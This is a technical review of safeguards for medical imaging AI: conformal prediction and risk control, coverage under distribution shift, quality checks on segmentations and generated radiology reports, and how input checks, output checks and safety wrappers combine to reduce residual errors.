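The guarantee also does not apply separately to sets with a single label. Some medical researchers have treated these sets as confident answers and referred the rest. Mehrtens and colleagues use a task with two labels to show why this is unsafe. A 90% guarantee holds if 80% of patients get the right single label, 10% get both labels and 10% get the wrong single label. It also holds if 90% get both labels and 10% get the wrong single label, in which case every single-label answer is wrong. Single-label sets are usually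 more accurate than that, but only because the classifier's confidence is informative. A hospital that wants to control the error rate among its answers should use a method that bounds selective risk.

Prediction sets are also less useful when there are few labels. A set that contains both "benign" and "malignant" gives a doctor no information. When Mehrtens and colleagues grouped the seven skin conditions under these two labels, most of the sets contained both.

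### Conformal risk control and warnings on an outline

An outline isn't simply right or wrong, so a set of labels does not suit it. *Conformal risk control* limits the average of any loss between 0 and 1 that can only fall as the system becomes more cautious. Let λ measure caution, and let L_j(λ) be the loss on calibration case j. The method picks the smallest λ for which

(Σ_j L_j(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ δ

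where n is the number of calibration cases and δ is now the target for the average loss. The extra 1 stands for the worst possible loss on the new case. If the loss is 1 when a set misses the true label and 0 otherwise, then 999 cases and a target of 10% allow 99 misses. The threshold is again the 900th smallest score, so split conformal prediction is a special case.

Paul and colleagues used this method to decide which parts of a lesion's outline a reviewer should check. One network outlines the lesion, and a second estimates how likely each pixel is to be wrong. The software highlights pixels whose estimate is above a threshold and leaves the outline unchanged. The loss is the share of an image's wrong pixels that the software fails to highlight, and the target was an average loss of at most 20%.

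Most wrong pixels lie close to the outline, where a reviewer would probably look anyway, so a single threshold can meet the 20% target mainly by highlighting those. More serious errors, such as a missed part of a lesion, can lie further away. Paul and colleagues therefore calibrated one threshold for pixels within 5 pixels of the predicted outline and another for the rest of the image. For each threshold, they used only the calibration images with errors in that region.

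| Images | Thresholds | Errors missed near outline (%) | Errors missed elsewhere (%) | Area highlighted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | One | 13.7 | 31.8 | 9.8 |
| Skin lesions | Two | 18.8 | 19.3 | 11.4 |
| Breast ultrasound | One | 11.8 | 36.4 | 15.1 |
| Breast ultrasound | Two | 17.6 | 20.9 | 20.0 |

Separate thresholds brought the share of distant errors missed close to the target, but left more area to review. The extra work was spread unevenly across images. In the worst 5% of ultrasound images, the software highlighted at least 38.5% of the picture. Highlighting a larger area with a single ranking was not enough to reach the target. When the researchers highlighted as many top-ranked pixels in each skin image as the two thresholds did, they still missed 28.4% of distant errors.

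The guarantee applies to the average over many possible calibration and test sets, so the 20.9% for ultrasound does not contradict it. Across 500 random divisions of the ultrasound images, the average was 19.3%, but the rate exceeded 20% in 43% of the test sets. A hospital that calibrates once can't know whether its own rate will exceed 20%. The ultrasound data also lack patient identifiers, so images from the same patient may appear in both the calibration and test sets, which would weaken the assumption of independence.

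Calibration cannot make up for a poor error map. With a much simpler error-predicting network, the two thresholds still met the target on skin lesions, but the software had to highlight 17.8% of the area instead of 11.4%. In one ultrasound image, the outlining network missed a small lesion and the error map barely changed, so the software highlighted only part of the lesion. A separate check for empty outlines might catch such a case. The groups here are regions of an image rather than groups of patients, and the software missed 22.4% of distant errors in malignant ultrasound cases, slightly more than average. Paul and colleagues did not test whether reviewers work faster or correct more errors with the highlights.

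### When the new patients differ

The counting argument fails when new cases are not exchangeable with the calibration cases. If a new scanner makes the true labels look less plausible, so that 25% of their scores exceed q instead of 10%, coverage falls to 75%. The software still returns sets, with no sign that coverage has dropped.

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) cites a result that set coverage can fall by at most the *total variation distance* between the old and new distributions of scores. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. A distance of 0.15 would leave set coverage of at least 75%. But the scores depend on the true labels, so a hospital can estimate this distance only with labelled cases of its own.

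Measured losses range from slight to severe. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a tumour classifier on slides from three clinics and tested it on slides from two others, where the coverage of its prediction sets fell below the target. The guarantee also failed on images from the original clinics when only the proportions of healthy and tumour tissue changed. Paul and colleagues applied their two skin-lesion thresholds to 200 images from another collection, and the software missed 26.2% of distant errors, above the intended maximum of 20%.

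The largest drop in coverage among these medical studies occurred with patient records rather than images. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models that predict chronic kidney disease. On patients from a different source, the prediction sets contained the correct label only 22% to 25% of the time, against a target of 90%. Two of the models gave nearly every patient a single, seemingly confident label, and about three-quarters of those labels were wrong.

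A general alarm for distribution shift may not identify when conformal prediction fails. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* examined tasks on tabular data in a COVID-19 case study. Coverage of the prediction sets was close to 90% in validation but ranged from 12% to 100% in later tests. Two standard detectors flagged a shift in every task, including those where the sets still worked well.

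### Weights, groups and local recalibration

If developers know how the population has changed, they can weight the calibration cases to match it. Under covariate shift, each case gets the weight w(x) = p_deploy(x)/p_train(x), which is large for images that are more common in the new setting. The threshold becomes the smallest q for which the calibration cases scoring at most q carry at least 90% of the total weight, where the total includes the new case's weight. With equal weights, this is again the 900th of 999 scores.

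These weights are hard to estimate for images, because they require a ratio of two densities over thousands of pixels. If a single new image has more than 10% of the total weight, no threshold satisfies the rule and the system must return every label. Weighting can't help with a scanner whose images are unlike any in the calibration set.

A change in a disease's prevalence is easier to handle, since a hospital can estimate it from past records. Suppose pneumonia rises from 10% of patients in summer to 30% in winter but looks the same in both seasons. Each pneumonia case in the calibration set then gets a weight of 3 and each healthy case a weight of 0.78. Weighting reduces precision somewhat, because the 999 weighted cases are only about as informative as 690 unweighted ones.

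Group-wise conformal prediction sets a separate threshold for each group of patients, so the guarantee holds within every group and still holds if the groups' proportions change. It needs calibration cases from every group. At a 10% error level, a group with fewer than nine cases gets no useful threshold, and with 50 cases the true coverage of its prediction sets could easily be anywhere from 81% to 97%. Separate thresholds for every combination of two sexes, three skin tones and seven skin conditions would require 42 groups. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that developers with enough labelled data to do this might do better using it to improve the classifier.

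Neither version protects patients at a hospital that differs in unknown ways. The most direct remedy is to recalibrate on labelled local cases. If an input check removes some scans first, the calibration cases must pass the same check. Mehrtens and colleagues restored set coverage at the two new clinics by using 1,000 of the clinics' images. Paul and colleagues used 100 images from the new skin collection. This reduced the average share of missed distant errors over repeated splits from 26.3% to 19.3%, while the highlighted area rose from 13.9% to 16.2%.

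Adaptive methods recalibrate continuously, enlarging the prediction sets after misses and shrinking them after successes. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, one of these methods restored average set coverage under severe shift, but the sets became much less informative. These methods also need the true label soon after each prediction, but a hospital may not have it until a biopsy or later scan confirms the diagnosis.

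## Checking the output itself: segmentations, measurements and written reports

Software can detect some errors in an outline of a heart without knowing the correct outline, because anatomy limits how its thousands of labelled points can fit together. In a cross-section, for example, a ring of muscle surrounds the cavity of the left ventricle, the main pumping chamber. If a network outlines two left ventricles, the outline must be wrong. A single label such as "pneumonia" has no internal structure to check, so a system that decides when to withhold it has to rely on a confidence score.

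Measurements and written reports can be checked in similar ways. Software often calculates a measurement, such as organ volume, from an outline, so a bad outline gives a bad measurement. A written report contains many separate claims, which software can compare with the image, stored measurements and earlier reports.

### Anatomical rules and shape models

The simplest checks use software to count the separate pieces in an outline, look for holes, test which structures touch and compare the volume with a normal range. These checks take little computation, and staff can see which one an outline has failed.

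Painchaud, Skandarani and colleagues also repair the outline in *Cardiac MRI Segmentation with Strong Anatomical Guarantees* (2019). They trained a type of autoencoder on heart shapes, so that each valid shape has a short code and similar shapes have similar codes. When a segmentation network produces an anatomically impossible outline, the software converts it into a code, moves to a nearby code for a valid shape, and converts that code back into an outline. A later version, *Cardiac Segmentation with Strong Anatomical Guarantees* (2020), applies the method to ultrasound as well as MRI.

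The guarantee covers only the rules the developers wrote down, so an outline of a normally shaped heart can still be too large or a centimetre out of place. Painchaud and colleagues report that the repair doesn't affect the overall geometric and clinical measures of quality, so it makes the outlines anatomically possible without making them noticeably more or less accurate on average. Repair can also remove a useful warning. An outline with two left ventricles suggests that the network has misread the scan, and a radiologist who sees only the repaired version will not know this. A hospital that uses such a method should therefore record every outline the method changes.

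### Agreement among several models

Another check is to have several models outline the same scan and measure how well their outlines match. *Pairwise Dice* is the average Dice score over all pairs of outlines. With M models there are M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so five models give ten.

For example, three models might segment a three-by-three grid of pixels, numbered 1 to 9 from left to right and top to bottom. Model A outlines the square {1, 2, 4, 5}. Model B outlines the same square shifted one column to the right, {2, 3, 5, 6}. Model C extends A's square down by one row, {1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8}.

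| Pair | Pixels in common | Dice score |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 2 × 2 / (4 + 4) = 0.50 |
| A and C | 4 | 2 × 4 / (4 + 6) = 0.80 |
| B and C | 2 | 2 × 2 / (4 + 6) = 0.40 |

The mean pairwise Dice is (0.50 + 0.80 + 0.40)/3 = 0.57, which is low enough to make the outline doubtful. If all three models had outlined A's square, the score would be 1, even if the tumour were at pixel 9.

Developers can also combine the uncertainty of every pixel into one number for the whole image, but the size of the object distorts this number. Networks are usually least certain along the edge of an object, and large objects have long edges. Williams, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic quality control framework for more reliable integration*, found this effect in white-matter lesions, which are small areas of damage in the brain. They added up the uncertainty over each scan, and low totals tended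 to go with bad outlines because scans with only a few tiny lesions have little edge to be uncertain about, and tiny lesions are the hardest to outline. Pairwise Dice largely avoids this problem because it divides the overlap by the size of the outlines.

### Estimating the Dice score without a correct outline

*Reverse classification accuracy* tests an outline by using it as teaching material. Valindria, Lavdas and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Classification Accuracy*, describe four steps:

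1. Run the segmentation model on the new scan to get an outline.
2. Build a second segmentation method from this one scan, treating the outline as if it were correct.
3. Apply the second method to a set of reference scans that experts have already outlined.
4. Calculate the Dice score on each reference scan and take the highest as the estimate for the new outline.

The estimate is max_k Dice(S_k, G_k), where S_k is the second method's outline of reference scan k and G_k is the expert's. If the scores on three reference scans are 0.35, 0.82 and 0.60, the estimate is 0.82. Valindria and colleagues use the maximum because a method built from a single scan can be expected to work only on scans that resemble it. A method built from a good outline should therefore score well on at least one reference scan, while one built from a bad outline should score poorly on all of them.

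They tested the idea on whole-body MRI scans of 35 healthy volunteers, with 15 organs and bones outlined in each. The best version of the second method stretched the new scan to match each reference scan and carried the outline along with it, without training a network. Its estimates differed from the true Dice scores by 0.05 to 0.07 on average, with correlations above 0.95. But those correlations pool all 15 structures, so they partly reflect that lungs are easier to outline than adrenal glands. A hospital would need to distinguish good outlines from bad ones of the same organ.

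When the researchers deliberately weakened one of the segmentation models, the method detected the failures in every structure except the bladder. The bladder is very bright on one of the MRI types they used, so even a bad outline contained enough of it for the second method to learn what a bladder looks like. In another test with a different version of the second method, the estimates were much less useful for measurements. The correlation between estimated and true error was 0.47 for volume and only 0.02 for the average distance between the two surfaces.

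The method is also slow. Robinson (2019), in *Automated Quality Control in Image Segmentation*, applied it to heart scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and the results came too late to rescan a patient who was still in the scanner.

A network that predicts the Dice score directly from an image and an outline is much faster. Robinson, Oktay and colleagues (2018), in *Real-time Prediction of Segmentation Quality*, trained one on 12,880 heart outlines with known scores. On 1,610 test outlines, its average error was 0.03, and it separated low-quality from high-quality outlines with 97% accuracy. For hospitals without expert outlines, the team also trained a network to reproduce the estimates of a reverse-testing method, which is slower but needs few labels.

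Such a network has to be trained on bad outlines, which should resemble the ones the segmentation model will produce. Williams and colleagues gave their network the outline together with a map of the segmentation model's uncertainty, and its average error was about 0.05. They claim that this kind of quality control reduces the number of outlines needing manual review by 84.5%, but that figure is the share of outlines the software did not flag, so a check that never flagged anything would score 100%. The figure also comes from test sets of 21 scans, in which the software flagged about three. With one of the checks behind the claim, removing the flagged outlines raised the average Dice score only from 0.84 to 0.85.

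### Testing the methods on realistic failures

*Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) compared most of these approaches on five collections of 3D scans and one simplified set of 2D images. In four of the 3D collections, some of the test scans differed from the training scans in ways a hospital might encounter. The brain-tumour test set included more low-grade cases, the heart test set included scans from three additional scanner manufacturers, and the prostate and COVID-19 test sets included scans from other institutions. The kidney-tumour collection had no deliberate shift but included enough difficult cases to produce failures.

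Each method's score was the area under its risk-coverage curve, with risk defined as 1 minus the Dice score. Pairwise Dice among five separately trained networks performed best overall. Pairwise Dice among repeated dropout runs came a close second and required training only one network instead of five. A network that predicts the Dice score was often third, but it did worse on the COVID-19 and prostate scans. The prostate collection had only 26 training scans, which is probably too few for the network to learn to recognize failed segmentations.

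The other methods ranked differently from one collection to the next. They included the average uncertainty of a single network, the Mahalanobis distance, and an autoencoder trained on correct outlines that flags unusual shapes. The Mahalanobis distance was best at recognising scans from a different source on most collections, but it was not among the best at finding bad outlines. Zenk and colleagues conclude that the two tasks may need different methods.

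On the kidney and COVID-19 scans, switching from a single network's average uncertainty to the ensemble's pairwise Dice raised the mean Dice score of the accepted outlines by more than 0.1, averaged over all thresholds. Not all of this gain comes from better error detection, because an ensemble also tends to draw better outlines. The ranking hardly changed when Zenk and colleagues measured errors by the distance between surfaces instead of Dice, so the advantage of pairwise Dice probably does not depend on Dice also defining the errors.

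The method failed in one kidney case, where the ensemble outlined tissue outside the kidneys and an extra kidney that did not exist. All the networks made the same error, so pairwise Dice was high and the method did not flag it. A rule that allows at most two kidneys would have caught the extra one. It would also flag many transplant patients, who have three because surgeons usually leave the old kidneys in place. This is another reason for such a rule to send a case to a person instead of correcting the outline automatically.

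### A second model with a different design

Models may share fewer errors if they have different designs. Gupta and Singla (2026), in *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation*, tested this on images from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A main model and a second model each outlined polyps, growths that can become cancerous, in the same image. Gupta and Singla used the Dice score between the two outlines to predict whether the main model had failed, meaning its true Dice score was below 0.5. Both models learned from one collection of images, and the tests used four others.

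The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for detecting failures. The last column leaves out images in which a model outlined nothing, so its second row covers slightly fewer images than the other rows.

| Check | All 1,223 images | Without empty outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Second model with a different design | 96.0 | 87.6 |
| Second model with the same design | 92.3 | 78.3 |
| How circular the outline is | 92.7 | 70.9 |
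| Running the main model on altered copies of the image | 90.5 | 62.1 |

A second model with the same design as the main model was useful even though it differed only in its random starting point and training run, but a different design worked better. The worst second model was MedSAM, a large general-purpose segmentation model, with an AUROC of 86.3% on all images. Its design differed greatly from the main model's, but it needs a box showing where to look, and the researchers drew that box around the main model's outline, so MedSAM's check was not independent.

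Circularity's apparent success on the full set comes mostly from empty outlines. Like other rules about shape, it can't detect when a neat oval surrounds the wrong patch of bowel.

Every method's full-set figures are less impressive than they look. The main model failed on 236 images, and in 177 of these it outlined nothing. All of those images contained a polyp, so an empty outline was always wrong. In a real examination, most of the video shows no polyp, so an empty outline is usually right.

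When both models outlined nothing, the researchers set the agreement to 0, although the models agreed completely. The two models with the same design both missed the polyp in 130 images, and this scoring counted all 130 as correct warnings. If the agreement had been set to 1, they would have been silent failures. In a real examination, however, a score of 0 would set off a false alarm whenever both models correctly found nothing.

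The model with a different design shared far fewer of these misses. The main model outlined nothing in 202 of the original 1,248 images, and the second model also outlined nothing in 25 of those 202. Gupta and Singla removed those 25 before calculating the AUROC figures because they considered two empty outlines uninformative. For a patient with a polyp, these shared misses are the most serious failures. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026), which tests uncertainty scores for outlines of many body structures, handles the same problem more openly. A structure that the network misses completely leaves no region to score, so the paper reports such cases separately as undetectable failures.

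### The false alarms of a hippocampus check

The hippocampus is a small brain structure that is important for memory. Doctors can use its volume to help diagnose Alzheimer's disease, so a failed outline of it could affect a diagnosis. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues, 2026) combines three existing programs that differ in method and training data. Two are neural networks, and the third matches the new scan to a set of brains that experts have outlined.

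The check has three steps. First, the software averages the three programs' probabilities at each point to get p. Next, it calculates the *entropy* of that average:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the average probability, p, is 0% or 100%, and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 50%. Finally, the software combines the entropy values over the area that at least one program outlined, plus a narrow margin, and flags the hippocampus if the result is above a threshold.

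Suppose the three programs put the probability for a point at 90%, 80% and 10%. The average is 60%, and the entropy of that average is 0.97. If all three give 60%, the entropy is still 0.97, but the variance between them is zero. Entropy therefore reflects doubt that the programs share as well as disagreement between them, which may be why it did better than variance in the tests.

The researchers counted an outline as failed if its Dice score was below 0.82. The entropy check caught 91.7% of failures, but only 44.2% of its flags were correct. Variance caught 83%, and about 35% of its flags were correct. According to Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues, a hospital that used the entropy check on 100 scans would have to review about 35 outlines, roughly 15 real failures and 20 false alarms. By the same figures, one or two failures would remain among the 65 unreviewed outlines.

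Reviewing 35 outlines saves time for a hospital that would otherwise review or draw all 100, but it adds a lot of work for one that would otherwise review none. As with input checks, a larger share of flags are false alarms when failures are rarer. About 17% of outlines failed in this example. If 2% did and the check performed equally well, only about 7% of its flags would be correct.

The study was small, with 59 patients in three groups. The researchers set a separate threshold for each group using 30% of its outlines and tested on the rest. The epilepsy group had only eight patients (16 hippocampi), so its threshold was based on about five outlines. Another hospital would need its own expert outlines to set a threshold, and might catch more or less than 92% of failures.

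### Checking the claims in a written report

Vision-language models, which take images and produce text, can write a radiology report from an X-ray. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) lists errors documented in such reports, including invented structures, diseases the patient doesn't have, findings on the wrong side of the body, wrong measurements and missing findings. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) gives examples from emergency patients. One model reported a collapsed lung that was not there. Other models wrote comparison statements, which the researchers marked as hallucinations.

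A sentence in a report can contain several claims, which a checker has to separate. For example, "There is an unchanged 7 mm nodule in the right lung" contains four: a nodule exists, it is in the right lung, it measures 7 mm, and it has not grown. Software can check the nodule's existence and position against the image, its size against a stored measurement, and its lack of growth against an earlier report.

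*Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports* (2025) describes a model that compares a report's findings with the X-ray, judging whether each finding is real and locating it in the image. The researchers created the training data by changing the names or locations of findings in genuine reports, which gave them more than 27 million pairs of images with true or false findings. An earlier version judged whole sentences and was sensitive to writing style, so the new one works with individual findings. Training on artificial errors may be a weakness, since a report-writing model may make mistakes that don't resemble a changed name or location.

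*CheXPoT* (2026) compares each finding in a finished report with evidence extracted from the X-ray, then rewrites the report without the unsupported claims. In tests on reports by MedGemma-4B, a medical vision-language model, precision (the share of reported findings that were correct) rose from 19.2% to 46.8%, and the F1 score from 23.0% to 49.4%.

Since F1 combines precision with the share of true findings that a report includes, that share must have risen from about 29% to 52%. Deleting claims can't raise it, so the rewritten reports must also contain correct findings that the originals lacked. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the system that extracts the evidence, which in effect reads the X-ray a second time. The original reports were very poor, and correction improved them greatly. But more than half of the reported findings were still wrong and nearly half of the true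 ones were missing, so a radiologist would still have to check every line.

Methods for checking a report against measurements and earlier reports are less developed. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026) proposes linking each important statement in a report to its evidence, such as a region of the image, a measurement or an earlier scan. A consistency checker would look for conflicts over left and right, measurements that don't match, unsupported claims, and conclusions that contradict the findings. If the nodule's stored measurement is 7 mm in the *left* lung and the earlier report gives 5 mm, the checker could flag both "right" and "unchanged" without analysing the image.

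Kazemzadeh and Naderi, who work for the company Xylemed, state that they report no clinical outcomes and claim no validated performance. The design seems sensible, and comparing two stored numbers is easy, but there is no evidence yet of how many errors it would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. The design also depends on the stored evidence being correct, because if software measured the wrong nodule, a report that repeats the measurement will still match it.

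Statements that something is absent are harder to check in this way, because "no collapsed lung" has no region or measurement to link to. For these, Kazemzadeh and Naderi would rely on report templates, consistency checks and the radiologist's own review. If the report omits a finding, there is no sentence to check, so another system or a person must read the image independently and compare the two sets of findings to notice the omission.

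## How the safeguards work together: residual risk, shared failures and joint rules

A hospital that combines an input check, robust training and an output check needs to know how many wrong answers still get through (the *residual errors*). Testing each safeguard separately doesn't give this number, because each one changes which images and errors reach the next.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a hospital uses a classifier on 11,000 images. The classifier gets 5% of the 10,000 ordinary images wrong and 30% of the 1,000 unfamiliar ones, which perhaps come from a new scanner. That makes 500 + 300 = 800 errors.

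An input check rejects 5% of ordinary images and 60% of unfamiliar ones. If, within each group, it is equally likely to reject images the classifier would read correctly and images it would misread, it leaves 475 of the 500 errors on ordinary images and 120 of the 300 on unfamiliar ones, or 595 of 800 in total. The check stops 60% of unfamiliar images but only 26% of the errors, because most errors were on ordinary images.

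The developers then retrain the classifier to make it more robust. Its error rate falls from 30% to 20% on unfamiliar images but rises from 5% to 6% on ordinary ones. Without the input check, the total number of errors is still 600 + 200 = 800. With the check, it is 570 + 80 = 650, which is 55 more than before retraining. Errors rise because the check was already rejecting most of the unfamiliar images, where the new classifier is more accurate, while it lets through nearly all the ordinary ones, where the new classifier is less accurate.

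An output check added to the original classifier might catch 60% of the remaining errors on ordinary images but only 20% of those on unfamiliar images, where the classifier is often confident and wrong. That would leave 475 × 0.4 + 120 × 0.8 = 286 errors. Developers who had tested the check only on ordinary images might have assumed a 60% catch rate everywhere and predicted 238.

| Checks in use | Errors, original classifier | Errors, retrained classifier |
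|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 800 |
| Input check | 595 | 650 |
| Output check | 440 | 400 |
| Both | 286 | 292 |

Retraining therefore helps if the hospital has only the output check, hurts if it has only the input check, and makes almost no difference if it has both. The table's figures depend on the checks catching the same share of errors for both classifiers, which may not be true after retraining.

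The input check rejects 500 + 600 = 1,100 images and accepts 9,900. If the output check withholds 10% of the accepted images, the hospital refers 1,100 + 990 = 2,090 cases, or 19% of its images. With the original classifier, selective risk falls from 7.3% to 286/8,910 = 3.2%. The classifier would have been wrong on 514 of the 2,090 referred cases and right on the other three-quarters or so.

For any number of groups, the calculation is

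residual errors = Σ_g N_g e_g (1 − r_g)(1 − c_g)

where N_g is the number of images in group g, e_g is the classifier's error rate on them, and r_g is the share of those errors that the input check stops. The last term, c_g, is the share that the output check catches *among errors that have already passed the input check*. Developers who measure c_g on all images may get it wrong, because the unfamiliar images that pass an input check are the ones that look most familiar.

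### Why miss rates don't simply multiply

In the example, the input check alone misses 595 of the 800 errors (74%) and the output check alone misses 440 (55%). Multiplying these rates gives 41%, or 327 errors missed by both checks, but this is correct only if the checks fail independently. Together they actually miss 286, because the input check works best on unfamiliar images and the output check on ordinary ones.

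Checks can also share a weakness, and then the product of their failure rates understates the combined risk. For example, the surgical instrument classifier in *OpenMIBOOD* often mistook unfamiliar robotic instruments for a grasper with high confidence, and most of their features also lay close to that class. An input check based on those features and an output check based on confidence could easily let through the same misclassified frames.

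Software engineers tested the independence assumption in the 1980s. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the versions' majority output. The method relies on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 versions of one program in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). According to Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded systems, each version went through a million automated tests, and many failed in the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

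Knight and Leveson limited this conclusion to the problem their programmers had solved. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* argues that the critics misdescribed it. The experiment shows that separate development is not enough to make failures independent, though it doesn't show how strongly two checks on a medical classifier depend on each other.

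A model by Eckhardt and Lee from 1985 explains why. Some inputs are harder than others, so any programmer is more likely to get them wrong. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input x. If two teams work separately, the probability that both versions fail on a random input is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If two versions failed independently, only the first term would remain. The variance is never negative, so they fail together more often than independence predicts unless every input is equally hard.

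The same reasoning applies to checks, with θ as the probability that a check misses an error. Suppose half the errors are easy to spot and half are hard, and each of two similar checks misses 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones. Each check misses 40% overall. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same error 16% of the time, but the actual rate is (0.1² + 0.7²)/2 = 25%.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to versions developed by different methods, A and B. The formula becomes

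E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is negative if inputs that are hard for one check tend to be easy for the other. If the second check instead misses 70% of the errors that are easy for the first and 10% of those that are hard for it, both checks miss only 0.7 × 0.1 = 7% of the errors. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that deliberately different designs can in theory fail together less often than independent ones would. A hospital choosing a second check should therefore look for one that catches what the first misses, even if another scores better on its own.

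It is hard to show by testing that two good checks rarely fail together. If each misses 1% of the classifier's errors and they fail independently, both will miss about 1 error in 10,000. To confirm with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, developers would need to test the checks on about 30,000 errors without a single joint miss. If the classifier gets 5% of images wrong, they would have to label about 600,000 images to find that many errors. Butler and Finelli make the same point about much lower failure rates in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at those rates, and that subjective arguments for it are too weak to take the place of experiments.

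### Input processors, output processors and safety wrappers

Engineers call a classifier *fail-controlled* if added checks turn most of its wrong answers into referrals. An *input processor* checks only the input, and an *output processor* checks only the classifier's output probabilities. A *safety wrapper* can use both, and also signals from inside the classifier.

*Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (2023) divides the results of a wrapped classifier into four groups. The table shows these groups for the invented example with both checks and the original classifier.

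| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | α_w = 78.4% | ε_w = 2.6% | 81.0% |
| Referred | φ_c = 14.3% | φ_m = 4.7% | φ = 19.0% |
| Total | α = 92.7% | ε = 7.3% | 100% |

A good wrapper stops as many of the classifier's errors as possible (φ_m, out of a total error rate ε) while discarding few correct answers (φ_c).

Researchers have compared the three designs on tabular data used to detect attacks in network traffic, failing components in machine data, and software errors in monitoring data. They left some kinds of attack, failure and error out of the training data so that the tests included unfamiliar cases. The input processor used a separate classifier to inspect each case. The output processor referred any answer with confidence below 80%, and the safety wrapper referred a case if either check flagged it.

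The table shows the percentage of all cases that the system answered wrongly and, in brackets, the percentage it referred. A random forest combines many decision trees, while logistic regression is a simple linear classifier.

| Data and classifier | No check | Input processor | Output processor | Safety wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic, random forest | 12.3 | 2.6 (22.2) | 12.3 (0.1) | 2.5 (22.3) |
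| Network traffic, logistic regression | 24.5 | 19.3 (22.2) | 1.7 (62.1) | 1.5 (72.3) |
| Component failures, random forest | 12.6 | 0.0 (12.6) | 12.6 (0.1) | 0.0 (12.6) |
| Component failures, logistic regression | 15.0 | 2.5 (12.6) | 13.2 (5.6) | 1.3 (17.6) |
| Software errors, random forest | 6.2 | 1.8 (6.6) | 5.6 (2.9) | 1.4 (9.2) |

The random forest was almost always at least 80% confident, even on unfamiliar cases. Its output processor referred at most 4% of the unfamiliar cases, while the input processor referred 82% to 100%. Logistic regression on network traffic gave the opposite result. The output processor removed nearly all the errors, but only by referring 62% of the cases.

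The wrapper always left the fewest errors or tied for the fewest, because it refers every case that either check refers. But the gain was often tiny. On network traffic with logistic regression, adding the input check to the output check lowered the error rate by 0.2 points and raised the referral rate by 10.2 points.

These results can also be used to test whether the checks fail independently. For component failures with logistic regression, the input processor missed about 17% of errors and the output processor about 88%. If the two failed independently, the wrapper would miss about 15% of errors. It missed only about 9%, so the checks complemented each other. On network traffic, the wrapper missed 6.1%, compared with about 5.5% expected under independence, so the two checks shared slightly more failures than expected.

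On three image collections, the output check was stronger than the input check. With the same convolutional network, an input processor referred 3.2% of images on average and left 18.1% wrong, while an output processor referred 32.7% and left 5.1% wrong. These figures need caution because the results reported for the input processor conflict. The researchers report that it referred at least 83% of the unfamiliar images, which made up a fifth of each test set. Those referrals alone would be more than 16% of all images, which is inconsistent with the 3.2% average. The researchers also chose the 80% threshold after looking at the results, and they give no confidence intervals.

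### One rule for unfamiliar and doubtful images

A wrapper with separate thresholds for unusual inputs and doubtful predictions can pass an image that is somewhat unusual and somewhat doubtful if neither score crosses its threshold. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) derives the best single rule for handling both problems.

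They assign a cost to each kind of mistake. Referring an ordinary image costs c_in, answering on an unfamiliar one costs c_out, and answering wrongly on an ordinary one costs 1 − c_in − c_out. Let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be the densities of image x among ordinary and unfamiliar images, and let m(x) be the probability of the most likely label, assuming the image is ordinary. Answering on x then adds this to the expected cost:

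(1 − c_in − c_out)(1 − m(x)) p_in(x) + c_out p_out(x)

Referring x adds c_in p_in(x). The system should refer the image if answering costs more. Dividing both sides by p_in(x) gives the rule:

refer x if (1 − c_in − c_out)(1 − m(x)) + c_out p_out(x)/p_in(x) > c_in

The first term measures doubt about the label, and the second measures unfamiliarity. If c_out is 0, the rule depends only on doubt and becomes Chow's rule. If c_in and c_out add up to 1, wrong labels on ordinary images carry no penalty and the rule depends only on the density ratio. The system also refers any image for which p_in(x) is 0, meaning that it could never occur among ordinary images.

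Suppose c_in and c_out are both 0.1, so the penalty for a wrong answer on an ordinary image is 0.8. A scan has m(x) = 92% and a density ratio of 0.6. The doubt term is 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064 and the unfamiliarity term is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Both are below 0.1, so a check using either term alone would pass the scan. Their sum is 0.124, so the joint rule refers the scan.

With the same costs, the joint rule refers every case that the two separate checks would refer, plus some others. To keep the number of referrals the same, a hospital would have to raise c_in. The joint rule would then answer on some images that a separate check would refer, such as a fairly doubtful scan that is very clearly ordinary.

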